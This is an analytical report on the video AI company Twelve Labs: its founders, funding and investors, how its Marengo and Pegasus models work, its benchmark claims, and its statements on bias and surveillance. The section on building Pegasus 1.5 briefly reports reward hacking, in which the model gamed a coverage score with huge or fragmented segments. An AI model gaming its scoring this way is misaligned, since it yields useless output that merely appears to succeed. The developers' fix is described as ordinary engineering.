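# Twelve Labs: its leaders, its backers and its position on video surveillance

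## Who founded, runs and finances Twelve Labs

Twelve Labs, now styled TwelveLabs, makes artificial intelligence models for searching and describing video. It has its headquarters in San Francisco and a second base in Seoul. The press release on its latest funding also lists operations in New York, Los Angeles and London (TwelveLabs, 2026). A customer with a large store of footage, such as a sports league or a film studio, has the software process the footage once and can then ask questions about it in ordinary language. In a TechCrunch profile, *Twelve Labs is building AI that can analyze and search through videos*, Wiggers (2024) gave the example "When did the person in the red shirt enter the restaurant?" The software answers with the moment in the recording, and nobody needs to have watched or labelled the footage first.

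Twelve Labs describes its products as video foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that is trained once, at great expense, and can then do many different jobs. A video foundation model is trained on video, including its sound and speech, and its jobs include search, description and classification. Intel Capital argued in *Investing in Twelve Labs* that older video software was harder to adapt when a customer wanted it to recognise something new. Twelve Labs sells two families of models, Marengo for search and Pegasus for writing text about a video. In October 2026 it added Jockey, an agent (a program that carries out a chain of steps by itself) that finds clips, gives reasons for choosing them and assembles a rough cut. Users can call Jockey from ChatGPT or Claude, according to a ZDNet Korea report by 이 (2026), *트웰브랩스, 영상 이해 AI로 검색·분석·편집까지 자동화*.

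### From the Cyber Command to a company

Jae Lee, whose Korean name is Lee Jae-sung, co-founded Twelve Labs, has led it and has done nearly all of its public talking. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and interned at Samsung Electronics and Amazon, both of which later invested in Twelve Labs. He then returned to South Korea for compulsory military service in the defence ministry's Cyber Operations Command, as The Chosun Daily reported in *Nvidia-backed Twelve Labs is building AI that understands videos like humans* (2024). His title at the ministry was lead data scientist, according to the biography printed with *How TwelveLabs Built Video AI Infrastructure by Rejecting Every Shortcut*, an article based on a podcast interview with him.

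Lee has said that the idea for the company came out of that service. In NEA's *How Jae Lee put Twelve Labs at the forefront*, an interview by one of his investors, he recalled starting the company "with four of my best friends", whom he had met at the command, where they were working on video understanding. Conscripts live in barracks, so they had long evenings to argue about which problem might be worth working on for the next 10 or 15 years. The Chosun Daily reports that the group discussed research papers, and that the first of them to finish his service kept coming back to visit so that they could go on studying.

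These accounts are broadly consistent, but it is hard to establish what the soldiers were building. Sean Barclay, the company's lead product designer, told Brandfetch in *The Motion-First Rebrand of Twelve Labs* that they were working on serious national security problems and found the existing video technology too weak. Neither Barclay nor Lee named a system they worked on or said what footage it was for. All of this testimony also comes from people at the company, which sells to governments and so benefits from a military pedigree. There is little doubt that the founders served, but the details of their research rest on their word.

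Barclay's account also corrects a small point in Lee's. Only three of the five founders, Jae Lee, Aiden Lee and SJ Kim, met at the command in 2018. Soyoung Lee and Dave Chung joined them afterwards. The Org's *Soyoung Lee* supports this, placing the future co-founder at the accounting firm PwC from July 2018 to September 2020, in a job auditing and advising companies on technology. For a while, the founders who were still in the military met the others in cafés, and at one point the young company worked out of a bagel shop.

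Sources give different founding dates for Twelve Labs. Lee told NEA it was 2021, and his World Economic Forum biography, *Jae Lee*, gives the same year. The Chosun Daily gives 2020, as does a profile of the company by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The AWS profile repeats a phrase about the "burgeoning AI market" almost word for word from the newspaper article, so its date may well come from there too. The Org lists Soyoung Lee at the company from January 2021. Most likely, the founders began working together during 2020 and the company itself dates from the start of 2021.

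### The founders' jobs and the executives who came later

Jae Lee has been chief executive throughout, and ZDNet Korea still quoted him under that title in October 2026. Aiden Lee is the chief technology officer. Welcome to the Jungle's *Twelve Labs*, a directory entry for job seekers, lists an earlier deep learning internship at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, followed by military service as a machine learning engineer at the command. Soyoung Lee runs go-to-market, which covers sales, marketing and partnerships. RAISE Summit's speaker biography, *Soyoung Lee*, lists government among the industries this work covers, along with media, sports, advertising and cars.

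Less is public about the other two. SJ Kim (Sung Jun Kim) was a lead software engineer at the command and before that a cybersecurity researcher at Sungkyunkwan University. Dave Chung led a project team at a Yonsei University institute, planning a government-funded programme on "Web 3.0". The directory lists both as co-founders with no other title. Nothing the company has published recently makes clear what they do now or whether they still work there.

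The company has also recruited senior people from outside. Minjoon Seo, who directs a language research laboratory at KAIST and invented BiDAF, a well-known early network for answering questions about a text, became chief scientist in February 2023 (Seo, 2023, *Why I joined Twelve Labs as the Chief Scientist*). TwelveLabs' *About us* page lists two Stanford professors, Fei-Fei Li and Silvio Savarese, among the company's advisers. Such advisers lend their names and some of their time, and the page does not indicate that they have a say in decisions.

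The most prominent hire was Yoon Kim, whom the company made president and chief strategy officer in December 2024. According to the company's announcement (Twelve Labs, 2024), he had been chief executive of Novauris Technologies, a speech recognition firm, and joined Apple when it bought Novauris in 2013. At Apple he led teams working on speech recognition for Siri and iPhone dictation. He was later chief technology officer of SK Telecom, the South Korean mobile operator, and then a partner at Saehan Ventures, an investment firm. Wiggers called him "a key architect behind Apple's Siri", and Twelve Labs credits him with a "pivotal role" in developing it.

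Jae Lee admitted that such a young, small company does not usually hire a president, and gave customer demand as the reason for doing so. Kim was to help with acquisitions, expansion abroad and keeping the teams working toward the same goals, and he would give the company "a unique talent advantage in South Korea". He was to split his time between San Francisco and Seoul. Lee did not dwell on Kim's connection to SK Telecom, his former employer, which became a shareholder in the funding round that the company announced the same day.

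It is uncertain whether Kim is still president in late 2026. The last dated evidence of him at the company is from October 2025, when Paritosh Mohan joined as vice president of engineering and named Kim among his new colleagues in *Why I joined TwelveLabs* (Mohan, 2025). Neither the July 2026 funding announcement, which quotes Jae Lee and three investors, nor ZDNet Korea's report on Jockey mentions Kim. These omissions are weak evidence that he has left, because a chief executive normally speaks on such occasions, and there is no sign of a public announcement of his departure. Mohan's list also omits Seo, SJ Kim and Dave Chung, but he was greeting only a few colleagues, so the list is poor evidence of who worked there.

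The company was still small when Kim joined. In June 2024 it planned to nearly double its staff by adding more than 50 people by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twelve Labs raises $50M for multimodal AI foundation models* (2024), which implies a target somewhat above 100. In December Lee told Wiggers that the company had 73 full-time employees, well short of that target.

### The money

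Start-ups sell shares in rounds. The first is the seed round, and later rounds are lettered, starting with Series A. Each round usually has a lead investor, who negotiates the terms for the other investors. A "strategic" investor is a company that wants something from the start-up besides a return on its shares.

The table below uses the announcement by Twelve Labs (2022) for the seed funding, The Chosun Daily for 2023, WOWTALE's *Twelve Labs Earns $50 Million Series A* (2024) for the Series A, and the company's own releases for the last two rounds.

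| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Korean participants | Others named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Seed | About $5 million | Index Ventures | None named | None named |
| 5 December 2022 | Seed extension | $12 million | Radical Ventures | None named | Index Ventures, WndrCo, Spring Ventures, individual investors |
| October 2023 | Strategic | About $10 million | None named | Samsung Next | Nvidia, Intel |
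| 5 June 2024 | Series A | $50 million | New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and NVentures, Nvidia's venture arm | Korea Investment Partners | Index Ventures, Radical Ventures, WndrCo |
| 12 December 2024 | Strategic | $30 million | None named | SK Telecom | Databricks, Snowflake, HubSpot Ventures, In-Q-Tel |
| 1 July 2026 | Series B | $100 million | NEA and Naver Ventures | Naver Ventures, Korea Investment Partners | Amazon, Radical Ventures, Index Ventures, Quadrille Capital, Red Bull Ventures |

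The $5 million figure is the $17 million that the company gave as its total seed funding, minus the $12 million extension. The six amounts add up to $207 million, and SiliconANGLE's *TwelveLabs raises $100M to bring superintelligence to AI video models* (2026) puts the total at "more than $207 million", so a large unannounced round is unlikely.

Samsung almost certainly invested in Twelve Labs in October 2023 with Intel and Nvidia, though the company often names Samsung as a backer without giving a date. The Chosun Daily wrote that Nvidia, Intel and two companies it did not name invested together that month. Shim explained the decision for Samsung Next, an investment arm of Samsung, in *Why we invested in Twelve Labs, the future of video understanding*, and described the Pegasus-1 model as recently announced. Intel Capital used much the same words about Pegasus-1 when it explained its own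 investment. The fourth company may have been Korea Investment Partners, which WOWTALE counted as an existing shareholder by June 2024, but this is a guess.

It is unclear when Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, first invested. YJ Park, a partner at its venture arm, said in the July 2026 release that Twelve Labs was "the first investment NAVER Ventures ever made", which suggests an investment before the Series B. The Korean news agency Newsis reported it the same way in 오 (2026), *남들 챗GPT 쫓을 때 영상AI 판 트웰브랩스…네이버·아마존 실탄 투입*. But Naver appears in none of the earlier rounds. Since the funding totals leave so little unexplained, the first purchase was probably small, counted towards the Series B, or made from an existing shareholder.

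The Series B dates from 1 July 2026, as WSGR, the law firm that advised on the deal, confirms, but several websites that compile data on start-ups place it in 2024 or 2025. YesPress dates it to October 2025 and adds a $3 million investment by the creator of the television series *Squid Game*, which the company's July 2026 list of investors does not support. Salestools' *Twelve Labs Raises $100M Series B* includes Nvidia among the investors and gives a valuation of $500 million and a total raised of $145 million. That total cannot be right, because the company had already raised $107.1 million before the round. The valuation is also unreliable, because the release does not give one.

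### What the backers get besides shares

In-Q-Tel is the investor most directly relevant to surveillance. It is a nonprofit venture capital firm in Arlington, Virginia, that backs start-ups whose technology can serve US intelligence agencies. Its share of the $30 million is not public. In-Q-Tel helps Twelve Labs more through introductions than through money. The article based on Lee's podcast interview describes it as an investor "providing interface to agencies". The investment does not show that any agency has bought the product, and Lee told Wiggers only that it reflected the technology's potential in many sectors, including national security.

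Databricks and Snowflake invested in the same round for more ordinary commercial reasons. Both sell systems for storing and analysing company data. Marengo turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and clips with similar meaning get similar numbers. Customers need a database that can search these lists. As part of their investments, the two firms agreed to make their databases work with Twelve Labs' output. Databricks customers can now call the embedding service from their existing data pipelines, while Snowflake began building connectors into Cortex, its own AI service. Customers who already keep video data with either firm have less reason to move it, and Twelve Labs reaches buyers its own small sales force would have taken years to meet.

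By the time of its Series A, Twelve Labs was using Nvidia's H100 processors and several Nvidia software tools in its platform, so Twelve Labs' growth also meant more demand for Nvidia's chips.

Amazon has the strongest position of all, because it is a supplier, a sales channel and a shareholder. Twelve Labs had an earlier big cloud partner in Oracle, with which it announced a multi-year deal in December 2022 to secure computing power for training, as reported in DBTA's *Twelve Labs Receives $12M in Seed Round, Partners with Oracle*. Twelve Labs later trained models on Amazon's machines, received help through Amazon's programme for start-ups and signed a three-year Strategic Collaboration Agreement, all of which AWS describes in its profile. It also began selling its models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for giving cloud customers access to models from many developers.

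The Series B tied Twelve Labs more closely to AWS. AWS is now its "preferred" cloud provider, and Twelve Labs has made a multiyear commitment that includes adapting its inference to Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Inference, which means running a finished model on customers' video, is likely to be a heavy running cost for a company that processes millions of hours of footage. New models will also launch first on AWS, which formalises something close to existing practice. Twelve Labs released Marengo 3.0 at Amazon's own conference in Las Vegas, although customers could also get it directly from Twelve Labs on the same day (TwelveLabs, 2025).

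The announcement omits the terms that would show how dependent Twelve Labs has become on Amazon. It does not give the commitment's value or length, or define how long "first" lasts before a model can appear on a rival's cloud. "Preferred" leaves room for other suppliers. Still, some of the money Amazon invested will presumably return to it as cloud fees, and each month of tuning software for Trainium makes a move to other chips more expensive. In exchange, Twelve Labs gets distribution. The podcast article credits Bedrock with more than 30,000 enterprise agreements in seven weeks but does not define an agreement, which could mean a signed contract or only a click to accept terms of use. It also reports tenfold revenue growth without giving a starting figure.

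Only some of the earlier backers invested again in 2026. *트웰브랩스, 1500억원 시리즈B 유치…'영상 초지능' 고도화* (김, ZDNet Korea, 2026) lists Radical Ventures, Korea Investment Partners and Index Ventures as returning shareholders, and Quadrille and Red Bull as new ones. It does not list Nvidia, Intel, Samsung, SK Telecom, Databricks, Snowflake or In-Q-Tel. Nvidia's absence is notable because the round commits Twelve Labs to a competing chip. All seven may still be shareholders, since an investor that sits out a round normally keeps its shares and owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

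### Board seats and control

As a private company, Twelve Labs does not have to publish its accounts or name its large shareholders. The 2026 release names no directors and gives no shareholdings or voting terms. Lead investors commonly ask for a board seat and a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. Index, Radical, NEA and Naver might therefore be expected to have seats, but this is an inference from how such deals usually work. The most likely individuals are Rob Toews of Radical, whom DBTA mentions in its report on the 2022 round, and Tiffany Luck of NEA, who interviewed Lee and spoke for her firm in 2026. It is also unknown whether In-Q-Tel or Amazon has any right to attend board meetings or to see information that other shareholders do not.

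Jae Lee sits on the board of the Republic of Korea Foundation Model Association alongside people from Samsung, SK and LG, according to the World Economic Forum. Companies from two of those three groups own part of Twelve Labs. Lee's seat at the association is the only board seat clearly on record. It is not public how much of Twelve Labs he and his four co-founders still own after six funding rounds, or whether they could outvote their investors on questions such as which governments to sell to.

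## How the Marengo and Pegasus models work

Jae Lee defends the company's approach with a claim about intelligence in general. In TwelveLabs' July 2026 funding announcement, he described a bet made five years earlier that machine intelligence rests on "recorded reality in motion, not language", and added that "language is downstream of understanding." He seems to mean that people write about events after they have happened and been understood. A model that learns mostly from text learns from these accounts, which leave out a great deal. Footage leaves out less, and anyone can check a model's description against it.

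### What frame sampling leaves out

Video often runs at 30 frames a second, so an hour contains 108,000 frames. A language model that accepts images converts each frame into tokens, the small units it processes, and every token takes computing time. Many systems therefore keep only one frame a second, which is 3,600 an hour, or about 3%. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* describes this kind of sampling for an older Gemini model. Google took one frame a second and kept at most 256 frames from most test videos. For an hour of footage, that cap would leave one frame every 14 seconds.

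Mascari (2026), in *Video vs Text for Public Sector*, set out the company's objections for US defence and intelligence buyers. He argued that sampling destroys the timeline because brief actions and transitions fall between the sampled frames. He also argued that language models' answers are guesses based on what usually happens in the world, not on what happened in the footage. Some models give much the same answers when the frames are shuffled, which Mascari took as proof that they do not reason about time.

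The objection about the timeline is valid but narrow. Mascari cites the SlowFocus paper, which describes a trade-off between detail in each frame and coverage of the whole video when computing power is limited. But the objection applies more to a setting, the maximum number of frames, than to a type of model. Google raised its own limit to 7,200 frames for a test on hour-long videos.

Mascari bases his points about guessing and shuffling on a paper from Apple, *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), but he overstates what it shows. The paper reports both effects, but mainly as faults in the test questions. The order of the frames does not affect the answer to a question about a car's colour, so even a model with a perfect sense of time would score the same after shuffling. *Lost in Time* (2024) found the same problem in MVBench, a video question-answering test, where shuffling changed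 scores by an average of only 2.3%.

*What Happens When* (2025) gives Mascari more support. Models in that study kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after shuffling. The paper suggests that they infer a likely story from isolated frames, though this is still a hypothesis, and it also attributes the result partly to the benchmarks. Mascari sensibly advises buyers to run the shuffling test on any product they consider, but he does not give a result for Pegasus.

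### How Marengo finds a clip

Marengo does its heavy work before anyone asks a question. TwelveLabs' *Marengo 3.5*, the technical description of the current version, sets out the steps:

1. Software detects cuts and gradual transitions and divides the recording into segments of varying length. Fixed windows are simpler, but they can mix two unrelated shots.
2. The model converts each segment into an embedding, by default a list of 512 numbers. If a customer needs one embedding for the whole video, a further component combines those of the segments.
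3. The customer stores the embeddings in a database.
4. When someone searches, the model converts the query into an embedding of the same kind. The query can be text, an image, a sound or a combination.
5. The database returns the segments whose embeddings are nearest to the query's.

The usual measure of "nearest" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The calculation multiplies the embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the embeddings' lengths. (An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) The result is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

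Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, and a query came out as (0.6, 0.8). Every list in this example has length 1, so only the sum matters:

| Clip | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

The search would return the clips in that order. Some clip always ranks first, so if the archive did not contain the 0.96 clip, the 0.60 clip would be the top result, whether or not it showed what the user wanted.

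Eric Kim (2026), in *Marengo 3.5*, the model's launch post, acknowledged that similarity scores do not always show when a match is weakly supported. Marengo 3.5 can therefore return a separate uncertainty signal. TwelveLabs tested it on 1,000 captioned images by measuring calibration error, the gap between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Marengo 3.0's raw similarity scores, treated as confidence, had an error of 61.4, which made them a very poor guide to the chance of a correct match. The error was 9.6 with the new signal, and 33.1 for Google's Gemini Embedding 2 on raw similarity. The new signal is still not a general probability of being right, and the company tells customers to calibrate it on their own labelled examples.

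TwelveLabs launched Marengo 3.0 in December 2025, doubling the maximum video length to four hours (TwelveLabs, 2025). That version also added entity search, and it works in 36 languages and lets users combine an image with text in one query. Marengo 3.5, released on 31 August 2026, has no length limit for video that customers submit for background processing. Customers can now also attach timestamped text, such as a script or a match log, to a recording, and the model blends that text into the embeddings.

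In the company's tests on basketball, films, news and football, this extra text raised Marengo 3.5's average score from 55.84 to 67.94. Gemini Embedding 2 gained more, from 31.18 to 58.50. The result is slightly at odds with Lee's argument, because footage often doesn't contain a player's name or the game's score, and a person has to supply them in words.

### How Pegasus writes about a video

The *Pegasus-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives the fullest public account of Pegasus's design, although it describes an older version. Pegasus-1 had three parts. A video encoder, Marengo 2.6, turned frames and transcribed speech into embeddings. An alignment model converted these into a form that a language model could use and reduced the number of tokens to limit the computation that long videos required. The language model then wrote text based on this output and the user's instructions. According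 to TwelveLabs, the open-beta system had roughly 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The company trained the system in two phases, first on a large mixed collection that included more than 10 million videos with detailed written descriptions, and then on examples of instructions and good responses. The developers changed only some of the parameters in each phase to keep the model from losing old skills as it gained new ones.

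The video encoder and the language model both started from pretrained weights, which is relevant to Lee's argument. In the 2026 funding announcement, TwelveLabs described its models as "born in video" and contrasted them with language models that watch video. Pegasus-1 was, in part, the second kind, a language model that relied on an unusually good video encoder. Later versions may differ, but the company has said more about their training than about their architecture.

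Pegasus-1's scores were good for early 2024. It answered 59.9% of questions correctly on ActivityNet-QA, compared with 56.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 71.1% on NExT-QA, compared with 29.9% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded whether Pegasus-1's answers matched the reference answers. The Gemini figures came from Google's own report.

Pegasus-1's results were much less impressive on tests of how well it follows changes over time. On TempCompass, which uses reversed, slowed and sped-up clips, it averaged 57.1%, against 40.5% for random guessing. It beat the three open-source models in the comparison overall, but on relative speed it scored 44.2%, against 42.0% for guessing. According to the report, the model's long answers could lead to false output.

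Earlier versions of Pegasus answered questions about a clip, so users had to know roughly where to look. Kim and Hong (2026), in *Building Pegasus 1.5*, explain that users of Pegasus 1.5 define the kinds of segment they want and the facts to record about each. The model then processes up to two hours of video and returns a structured list. In the company's example, a user asks for every scoring play in footage of the 1963 US college basketball final. One entry runs from 12 to 20 seconds and records a two-point layup by Cincinnati.

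The developers trained this skill with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training favours those that score well. Their first score, temporal coverage, measured how much of the correct footage the model's segments included. The model learned to exploit this score, a problem researchers call reward hacking, by producing enormous segments or a mass of tiny ones that scored highly but were useless.

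The fix was to measure precision as well, which is the share of the marked time that is correct. In an hour-long game with six minutes of scoring plays, one segment covering the whole hour gets 100% for coverage but 10% for precision. Its F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, is about 0.18 out of 1. A second measure, Segment F1, pairs each predicted segment with at most one correct segment, so fragmented predictions also score poorly.

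Pegasus 1.6 has since added image analysis and handles first-person footage better. TwelveLabs' *Pegasus* documentation shows the model dividing a factory worker's footage into individual hand movements and recording which hand made each one.

### The memory that persists between queries

With the Series B, Twelve Labs announced a system that builds a lasting memory of every video and becomes more capable with each analysis it runs. SiliconANGLE described this memory as persisting between queries. Twelve Labs' *Release notes* describe a more ordinary feature called "knowledge stores", which are collections of videos and images that customers can search or hand to the Jockey agent. The platform extracts chosen facts once for each shot or whole video and stores them. Users can tag moments and filter searches by date, recording location or their own labels. According to the later release notes,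 a single video can be up to 24 hours long.

So the memory, as documented, is a searchable database. It saves work because the software need not analyse a video again for each question, and an agent with more videos has more to draw on. The notes contain no evidence that the models learn from a customer's queries, or that the system saves its conclusions from one question for use in the next. VideoDB, a competitor with a similar product, acknowledges this difference more openly in *Search over the Visual World* (2026), which describes VideoDB's own memory as persistent but not yet able to improve through use.

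### How well the models perform

The company's homepage gives Pegasus 1.5 a lead of "+13.1%" over Gemini 3.1 Pro on "Multimodal Prompting", which means instructions that combine text with a reference image. The figure comes from an internal test in which Pegasus scored 0.4555 and Gemini 0.3243, according to TwelveLabs' product summary. That is a gap of 13.1 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. On segmentation the scores were 0.4279 and 0.3370, a gap of 9.1 points, although the summary elsewhere gives 13.1% for both tasks.

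The test is a problem because Twelve Labs chose its videos, wrote its segment definitions and designed its measures. Kim and Hong had good reason to build a new test, since existing ones mostly use multiple-choice questions, and they describe several rounds of human checking. But they also trained Pegasus to score well on those measures, and Google presumably did not do this with Gemini. The result is decent evidence that training for a particular task helps with that task, but it does little to show that Pegasus understands video better in general.

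Marengo's scores also depend heavily on the choice of tests. For Marengo 3.0, TwelveLabs gives a combined score of 73%, against 55% for Amazon Nova and 52% for Google Vertex. Another company post from the time of the launch gives 78.5%, 61.8% and 50.2%. Nine months later the company published results on MMEB-v2, a public benchmark covering video, images and documents. Marengo 3.0 came last of four models with 58.04, behind Amazon Nova (65.51), Gemini Embedding 2 (66.14) and the new Marengo 3.5 (72.33). Marengo 3.0 was not designed for documents, and it comfortably beat both rivals on the company's sports tests. Nevertheless, in July 2026 the company was calling Marengo 3.0 the world's most powerful video embedding model.

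Outside evidence is scarce. In *MVEB*, El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026) compared 33 publicly available embedding models and found no overall winner. They did not test Marengo, but their results bear on Lee's argument. The top-ranked model was an adapted multimodal language model, which processed at most 64 frames of any video. A multimodal language model without special training for embeddings did very badly at matching text to video. Specialised training therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it can start from a language model.

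*Search over the Visual World* reports the most direct outside test of Marengo. VideoDB had a general-purpose model describe six frames from every five seconds of video, then searched the descriptions and re-ranked the results. It compared this pipeline with Marengo 3.0 on 885 videos and 9,834 queries. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct item first.

| Dataset | Queries | VideoDB | Marengo 3.0 |
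|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD (short clips) | 5,476 | 70.10% | 67.86% |
| YouCook2 (cooking) | 1,152 | 65.96% | 47.07% |
| VATEX (varied web video) | 3,000 | 83.46% | 85.43% |
| MSR-VTT (varied web video) | 206 | 72.82% | 62.62% |
| Unweighted average | | 73.09% | 65.75% |

Among the first 50 results, Marengo was slightly ahead, with 96.42% against 96.07%. VideoDB, a competitor, gave itself advantages by writing separate instructions for each dataset and picking the best of eight re-ranking set-ups, while Marengo ran with one standard configuration. Customers would also get part of that advantage, because Marengo does not offer dataset-specific instructions. The comparison does not include Marengo 3.5.

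VideoDB also varied the number of frames, using GPT-5.5 to write the descriptions. The right video came first 77.65% of the time with one frame every five seconds, and 78.97% of the time with five frames a second, which is 25 times as many. These queries mostly describe what a video shows, so the result is weak evidence about questions of order or cause. For ordinary search, however, it is evidence against the idea that sampling ruins a system.

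There appears to be no independent test of Pegasus 1.5 or 1.6, or comparison of either with Gemini 4. The table on TwelveLabs' *Pegasus 1.6* page compares features, not accuracy, and includes no competitors newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. TwelveLabs also promises better recognition of people and characters, "narrowing the gap with leading models", and so concedes that Pegasus is behind those models at naming who is on screen.

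General models have meanwhile improved. On the benchmark in *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (September 2026), whose questions span several videos, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the best open-source model by 22.1 points. Gemini helped decide some of the benchmark's correct answers, but the researchers estimate that this added only about 1.5 points to the Gemini models' accuracy. The comparison does not show how Pegasus would rank, but it makes it harder to assume that general models are weak at video.

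The case for specialised video models still holds for searching large archives, but it is narrower than Lee suggests. Rereading thousands of hours of video for every question would be far too expensive, so customers need an index, and Marengo builds a compact one. By the company's figures, Marengo 3.0 processes an hour of video in about three minutes, against 30 for Google Vertex and more than 90 for Amazon Nova. But VideoDB built a competitive index from general-purpose parts, so needing an index does not prove that customers need video-first models. Pegasus has no proven advantage over the newest general models. Lee may partly agree. "Models commoditize," he said in the same July statement, and he expected the lasting value to lie in the layer that combines them.

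## What the leaders have said about bias, training data and safety

In 2023 Wiggers asked Jae Lee about possible bias in Twelve Labs' models. Lee replied that the company planned to release benchmarks and datasets on model ethics. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers, so a public one would have let outsiders check the models. When the two spoke again in December 2024, Wiggers reported that the company had still not released the benchmarks or datasets.

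Lee said that formal benchmarks were on the way and that a team was working on them. He also said that Twelve Labs tests every model for bias before releasing it. He said the benchmarks were late because the company wanted them to be "meaningful, practical, and actionable" and hoped they would set a standard for the industry.

Two years later, the benchmarks and datasets do not seem to have appeared. In February 2026, TwelveLabs' *Legal*, the company's index of policies and contracts, listed no bias report. This is weak evidence, because a company would be more likely to announce a benchmark on its research blog, and a small dataset would be easy to miss. But Lee wanted to set an industry standard, and other companies would need to find it easily in order to adopt it.

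Lee's explanation is a fair reason to take time over a benchmark that others will use, but it does not explain why the company keeps its own results private. If the company tests every model, it already has results and could publish them with a note on their limits. Its staff of 73 had plenty of other work in 2024, but by 2026 it had found time to build its own performance test for Pegasus 1.5.

### Local news and the 2021 study

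Wiggers explained his concern by citing a 2021 study that, he wrote, had found that a video model trained on local news could learn racist patterns, because local news tends to cover crime in a racialised way. The study was almost certainly *MERLOT*, by Zellers, Lu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Wiggers had covered *MERLOT* in June 2021 in VentureBeat's *This AI system learned to understand videos by watching YouTube*, where he made the same point about crime stories.

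The researchers filtered 27 million candidate YouTube videos down to 6 million and divided these into 180 million short segments, each pairing one frame with the words spoken around it. They trained the model to match frames to the transcript, fill in hidden words and put shuffled frames back in order. Nobody labelled the footage, so the model learned to connect pictures with whatever people tended to say over them. It beat the previous best results on 12 video question-answering tasks.

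About 30% of the selected videos were local broadcast news. The researchers noted that local news in the US spends a lot of time on crime, sometimes "in a racist and sensationalized manner". They cited earlier work that linked watching local news to more racialised beliefs about crime, and they found several crime topics in their own analysis of the transcripts. They concluded that "it seems likely" that a model trained on such footage would learn the same patterns.

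The researchers did not test this with an experiment, so Wiggers' word "found" is too strong. The study is better described as a well-argued warning. His 2021 article quoted the researchers as calling the risk "very likely", a phrase that may come from an earlier draft of the paper.

Removing the news might have made the model somewhat less accurate. On a test of visual common sense, the model scored 6.5 points higher after training on varied videos than after training on a similar number of how-to videos. But the varied set also included vlogs and other material, so the comparison does not show how much the news contributed. The researchers released MERLOT for research and advised against using it in products.

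Later studies have tested related questions. Mozilla Foundation's *Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) describes tests of 14 models that link images and text. With larger training sets, which came from the web at large rather than from news, the models became more likely to misclassify Black and Latino people as "criminals". Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, describes racial bias in a program that learned to tag articles from 20 years of the New York Times. That study concerns news, but in text rather than video. A more direct test of the 2021 warning would be to train one video model with local news and another without it, then compare how they describe the same people.

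Marengo could be vulnerable to this kind of bias because a similarity search always ranks some clips first. Suppose a shop has 500 clips of Black customers and 500 of white customers, all just shopping, and a guard searches for "shoplifter". If the model had learned no link between race and crime, and the clips were otherwise alike, the top 100 results would include about 50 from each group. If 75 of them showed Black customers, the model's training would have skewed the guard's list of innocent people. There appears to be no published test of this kind for Marengo.

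### What the company discloses about its models

The *Pegasus-1 Technical Report* warns that Pegasus-1's capabilities may not be fully reliable. It promises a setting that would let users ask for less detail, as a way to limit invented content. It also describes a fault it calls "language model runoff". For example, a model that recognises a beach may mention sunny weather and swimmers because beaches often have them, whether or not they are in the footage.

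The report's own examples suggest how easily such errors escape notice. One clip's title describes a "suspicious individual" recorded by a dashcam on a highway at night, and the developers asked what the man would do next. Pegasus-1 treated the man as the driver and answered that he would keep driving, which the developers judged accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro described a man in dark clothing walking beside the road, which fits the title much better, so Pegasus-1 had probably missed the person in the question. Gemini's answer is also uncomfortable, because it offered "commit a crime" as one possibility even though it answered that nobody could know what the man would do.

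In the other example, the developers asked for the coordinates of a compilation of Kyoto scenery. Pegasus-1 gave "exact coordinates" for a single bamboo grove. The developers praised this answer as accurate too, although the video showed several places, so no single location could be right.

The report's section on training does not describe a stage in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Pegasus may still filter its answers in some other way.

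The company's contracts put the risk of error on the customer. Twelve Labs' *Bonterms AI Standard Clauses (v1.0)*, which form part of its enterprise contract, describe outputs as "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate". This is ordinary legal caution about individual answers and doesn't contradict Lee's statement that the company tests its models. The clauses come from a template, and Twelve Labs left blank an optional box that would have banned discriminatory uses and automated decisions that seriously affect people and are made without adequate human review. The blank box does not by itself permit such uses, because enterprise customers must also follow a separate acceptable use policy.

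According to its *Privacy Policy* (2023), Twelve Labs could ask applicants about their organisation, its location and their intended use before approving an account. The section on user accounts in the 2025 terms of use requires accurate information and secure login details but does not mention an application. The company may still screen customers at another stage.

To check Lee's claim about bias tests, an outsider would need to know which model version the company tested, how it chose the videos, which groups of people it compared and how often the model made mistakes about each. It would also help to know what result would stop a release, since without such a limit a company can test every model and release it whatever the outcome. For one older model, AWS's *Pegasus v1.2* page refers customers to a separate model or service card, which would be a natural place for bias results because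 it covers development and performance.

Other developers have shown that public tests are feasible. *SONIC-O1* (2026) introduced a benchmark for models that process video with sound, released with its data and code, and found that performance varied between demographic groups. A Twelve Labs customer could in principle run Pegasus on the same material. For still images, Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents a fairness benchmark built around the consent of the people pictured. Both appeared after Lee's 2024 interview, so they don't show that he was slow then, but they make further delay harder to justify.

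### Training data and customers' footage

In the same interview, Lee said that the company's training data was part public domain and part licensed, and that none of it came from customers. Wiggers paraphrased these statements, and the term "public domain" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means material free of copyright, but people sometimes use it for anything the public can see, which would cover most of YouTube.

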